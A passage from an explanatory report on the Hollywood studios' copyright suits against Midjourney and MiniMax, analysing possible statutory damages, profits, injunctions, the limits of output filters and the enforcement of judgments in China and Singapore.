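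Visual artists have a different worry about the Adobe alliance, which needs no outside users and raises no obvious question of infringement. Its first tool produces finished concept art, the work concept artists are paid to do. A victory over Midjourney would not help these artists if Disney replaced them with a model trained on its own drawings. Adobe quotes Kyle Laughlin, a senior vice president in Disney's theme-park research division, as saying that the tools help designers there spend more time on creative details. *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasts Disney's growing investment in automation with its continuing layoffs.

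## What the studios could win

The studios want money for past infringement and a court order to prevent more of it. In each suit they ask for their losses and the defendant's profits, or for statutory damages, which the law sets within a range for each infringed work. They can choose between the two at any time before final judgment. When Disney and Universal filed the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* with Midjourney in October 2025, they had no estimate of what they were owed and expected to need expert witnesses to produce one.

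### One award for each work

The U.S. Code sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. A jury can choose any figure in the range, and the studios don't have to prove they lost anything.

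A studio can win only one award of statutory damages for each infringed work, however often the defendant copied it. The copyright scholar William Patry (2005) gives the example of someone who sells five million infringing copies of a novel and owes a single award. The Straight Arrow News headline *Disney, Universal seek $150K per image in new AI lawsuit* is therefore wrong, although the article itself correctly refers to each infringed work. A million pictures of Shrek might still persuade a jury to choose a higher figure for *Shrek*.

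The lists attached to the MiniMax complaint contain about 500 registrations for films and programmes. The table shows what the studios would receive if they proved infringement of 500 separate works, and what they would receive if the law counted characters or videos instead. The studios' letter to MiniMax named 51 characters and groups of characters. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that more than 600 million videos have been made with its models, and the last row is based on the assumption that one in 10,000 of them shows a studio's character.

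| What the court counts | Number | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each (wilful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 51 | $38,250 | $1.53 million | $7.65 million |
| Works (the legal rule) | 500 | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| Videos | 60,000 | $45 million | $1.8 billion | $9 billion |

The studios may not be able to prove that 500 works qualify for statutory damages. Damages do not increase with the number of registrations, according to the official notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, so a film registered twice counts once. The studios must also have registered each work before the infringement began or within three months of publication, according to JD Supra's *Photo collection*. This requirement should be easy to meet for old films but may be harder for new ones.

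The Ninth Circuit generally treats something as a separate work if it has economic value of its own. It held in 1997 that each episode of a television series can qualify for its own award, and in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023) it counted 2,700 photographs from one database separately. But in 1990 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reduced Disney's awards against a souvenir seller from six to two, reasoning that Mickey and Minnie were two works, however many poses Disney had registered. MiniMax could similarly argue that a picture of Homer Simpson infringes one character and not every registered episode in which he appears.

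But the studios call their lists representative, so they may add works. The training claim could matter more here than the output claim. If MiniMax's records showed that it had trained on 5,000 of the studios' films and episodes, and the training was not fair use, the maximum for wilful infringement would be $750 million.

Juries and judges often award far less than the maximum. In 2019 a Los Angeles jury awarded companies owned by Disney and Warner Bros. $75,000 for each of 819 films and programmes copied by VidAngel, a streaming service that let viewers skip offensive scenes. With a smaller sum for breaking the encryption on discs, the total was about $62.4 million. VidAngel was in bankruptcy and later settled for $9.9 million. Zillow had to pay a photo studio $1.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Owes Photo Studio $1.9 Million Award, 9th Cir. Affirms* (2023), or about $700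 a photograph. For 500 works, MiniMax would owe $37.5 million at VidAngel's rate and about $350,000 at Zillow's.

### Profits and lost licence fees

To claim a defendant's profits, the studios need to prove only its gross revenue from the infringement. The defendant must then prove its costs and how much of that revenue came from other sources. The Ninth Circuit does not let a copyright owner rely on a company's total revenue alone, so the studios would have to show a link between subscriptions and their characters.

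Midjourney's reported revenue was $200 million in 2023 and $300 million in 2024, according to the *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement*. If 1% of the 2024 revenue came from the studios' characters, that would be $3 million before costs. The studios would have to attribute a quarter of that year's revenue to their characters to reach $75 million, the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of 500 works.

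This route looks even less promising against MiniMax, which lost $250.9 million in 2025 after adjustments for share revaluations and similar items. Its consumer products brought in $53.1 million that year, including revenue from chatbot apps as well as Hailuo AI. The studios could instead claim the licence fees they should have received, but Disney's abandoned agreement with OpenAI set no cash price to use as a benchmark.

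Midjourney has asked its insurer to cover the studios' claims. A finding that it infringed wilfully could increase the damages and also put that cover at risk, because California law bars insurers from paying for losses caused by a policyholder's wilful acts. But copyright law defines "wilful" more broadly than the insurance rule does, so Midjourney might be found to have infringed wilfully and still be covered.

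### What MiniMax has told investors

MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman Islands company that owns the business, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. Before the listing, MiniMax told prospective investors that the worst case was the same $75 million plus an injunction, and that the studios might add claims. It also said that its training data might include other people's material without all the required consent. Companies routinely list such risks, so the statement is hardly an admission about the studios' films, but the studios' lawyers may still ask what prompted it.

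MiniMax denied the studios' allegations in its listing document, according to MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). In the annual report the following April, MiniMax's directors called the claims "without merit in all material respects". They said that Hailuo AI only responds to users' prompts and that the company gets no direct financial benefit from any infringement. A month later, Judge Blumenfeld found the claims plausible.

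MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) nonetheless reported no material contingent liabilities, meaning possible debts that depend on an uncertain event such as a verdict. Accounting rules let a company leave out a debt that it considers very unlikely or too small to matter. The announcement therefore reflects MiniMax's own opinion of the case and is not independent evidence of how it will end.

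The $75 million maximum has become easier for MiniMax to pay. It equals 95% of the company's 2025 revenue of $79.0 million, but MiniMax took in $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 alone. At the end of June it had $1.32 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 6% of which would cover the maximum.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is much larger than these figures, mainly because it covered many more works. Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. At the same price, the 500 works in the MiniMax complaint would bring the studios $1.5 million.

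Bloomberg Government estimates Anthropic's potential liability at trial at more than $1 trillion, roughly the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of the seven million pirated books. Anthropic faced a large class of authors and had already lost on fair use for those books. The studios have no such ruling and are suing for themselves rather than on behalf of a class.

The price per book is also a poor guide to the price of a film, because a jury would probably put a higher value on *Frozen* than on an average book in Anthropic's library. The settlement did not require Anthropic to change what its models produce, and such a change is much of what the studios want from Midjourney and MiniMax.

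### An order to change the service

Winning would not automatically entitle the studios to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that the winner must show four things:

1. It has suffered irreparable injury.
2. Money would not adequately compensate it.
3. The balance of hardships between the parties favours an injunction.
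4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

In *Disney v. Minimax*, the studios say they are losing control over who may use their characters and on what terms, and that MiniMax undercuts companies that pay for licences. They add that Hailuo AI's clips have grown from six seconds to ten, and they expect it to make film-length videos eventually.

MiniMax could reply that money would be adequate compensation, since Disney was willing to license over 200 characters to OpenAI. That is a fair point, but the Supreme Court said in *eBay* that willingness to license does not rule out an injunction. The studios are also helped by the VidAngel case, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction (one issued before trial) in 2017, partly because VidAngel's unlicensed service weakened the studios' position in negotiations with licensees. The studios mention preliminary injunctions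 in their complaints against Midjourney and MiniMax, but there is no report that they have asked a judge for one. After more than a year, they would find it difficult to argue that they cannot wait for trial.

The last two parts of the test would influence what a judge ordered. Shutting down Midjourney to stop pictures of Yoda would also stop many lawful pictures. The studios are instead asking the court to bar both companies from offering their services without "appropriate copyright protection measures". A judge would have to be more specific, because the federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. The order might list the protected characters and set a maximum failure rate for the measures.

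The cheapest measure is to refuse prompts that name a character, but that would miss prompts that only describe one, such as "black armor with light sword". Comparing each finished picture with reference images of the characters would catch more, but it would be more expensive and might block lawful parodies.

Retraining would go further. MiniMax has warned investors that a court might make it remove data and retrain its models, which it said would be difficult and expensive. But a model retrained without the studios' films could still generate Vader if the company left fan art in the training data. Retraining would also not change the models that MiniMax has already released. It released its H3 video model with open weights in the summer of 2026, so anyone can download it and run it without Hailuo AI's filters. An injunction could stop MiniMax from distributing H3 but could not recall the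 copies people already have.

A judge could also order MiniMax to stop serving customers in the United States. Such an order seems most likely if MiniMax ignored a narrower one. Leaving the US market would be harder for Midjourney because it is based there.

A lawyer at McKool Smith expects the Midjourney case to settle, with the company changing its model to prevent or greatly reduce copies of particular characters. He thinks Midjourney might also pay a substantial sum, but that Disney and Universal care more about stopping the copies.

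### How well filters work

There are no public measurements of how often Midjourney's or Hailuo AI's filters stop a studio's character from appearing. The best independent evidence is still the study by Luxi He and colleagues, which tested older models. Google's restrictions on Gemini show that a large service can block obvious requests, but they don't show how many other requests get through. The job samples that Midjourney must hand over, with their moderation records, should provide better figures.

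Even a very accurate filter would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose again that 60,000 of Hailuo AI's 600 million videos show a studio's character. A filter that caught 99% of them would miss 600. If it also wrongly blocked one in every thousand of the other videos, it would block about 600,000 lawful ones, or about ten for each infringing video it caught. A less strict filter would block fewer lawful videos but let more infringing ones through.

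In 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept Napster offline until its filter could block every song the record companies had identified, even though Napster said the filter already caught more than 99%. Midjourney could distinguish the case by pointing out that its users mostly make pictures that have nothing to do with the studios, whereas Napster's users mostly traded copyrighted music. A filter can also recognize a particular recording more easily than every possible picture of Shrek.

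### Collecting from China and Singapore

The studios would have little trouble enforcing a judgment against Midjourney, whose offices are in California. When they sued MiniMax, they promised to hold infringers accountable "wherever they may be based", according to Axios' *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax* (2025). A judgment against MiniMax will be harder to enforce if the company's money is in Shanghai or Singapore.

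China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, on the basis that American courts do the same for Chinese ones. But the guidance on foreign judgments that China's Supreme People's Court issued in 2021 excludes intellectual property cases. Even if a Chinese court applied that guidance to a studio's judgment, it could refuse to enforce the part of the award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, which could reduce any statutory damages the studio collects. SXJT could also argue in China that the American court lacked jurisdiction over it.

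The studios would have a better chance of enforcing a judgment in Singapore, where courts will generally enforce a final foreign judgment for a fixed sum if the defendant was present in the foreign country or accepted the court's authority. Nanonoble has argued the merits and filed counterclaims in Los Angeles, so it would struggle to deny accepting that court's authority. It could still object that damages for wilful infringement are a penalty, because Singapore's courts do not enforce foreign penalties. They also would not ordinarily enforce an American injunction under the same rule.

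The studios would also have to collect any award. MiniMax's $1.32 billion belongs to the whole group, and a judgment against Nanonoble would not automatically entitle the studios to cash held by its parent or sister companies. The studios did not name the parent, MiniMax Group Inc., as a defendant. They could try to add it, but they would then also have to establish jurisdiction over a Cayman Islands company.

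The studios may have the most leverage through the American companies that Hailuo AI depends on, including Apple, Google and Stripe. The studios could ask a court to redirect money these companies owe Nanonoble. An injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant disobey it, so the app stores would have good reason to remove Hailuo AI if MiniMax refused to add filters. MiniMax could find another payment company and keep its website running, but it would lose some customers.

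A US ruling is a greater threat to MiniMax because so much of its business is abroad. In the first half of 2026 it earned $70.8 million, or 61% of its revenue, outside mainland China. Only part of that came from the United States, but if MiniMax openly defied a US court, American software developers and businesses might also hesitate to buy its other AI models. MiniMax has $1.32 billion, so paying a $75 million judgment could be cheaper than giving up the American market.
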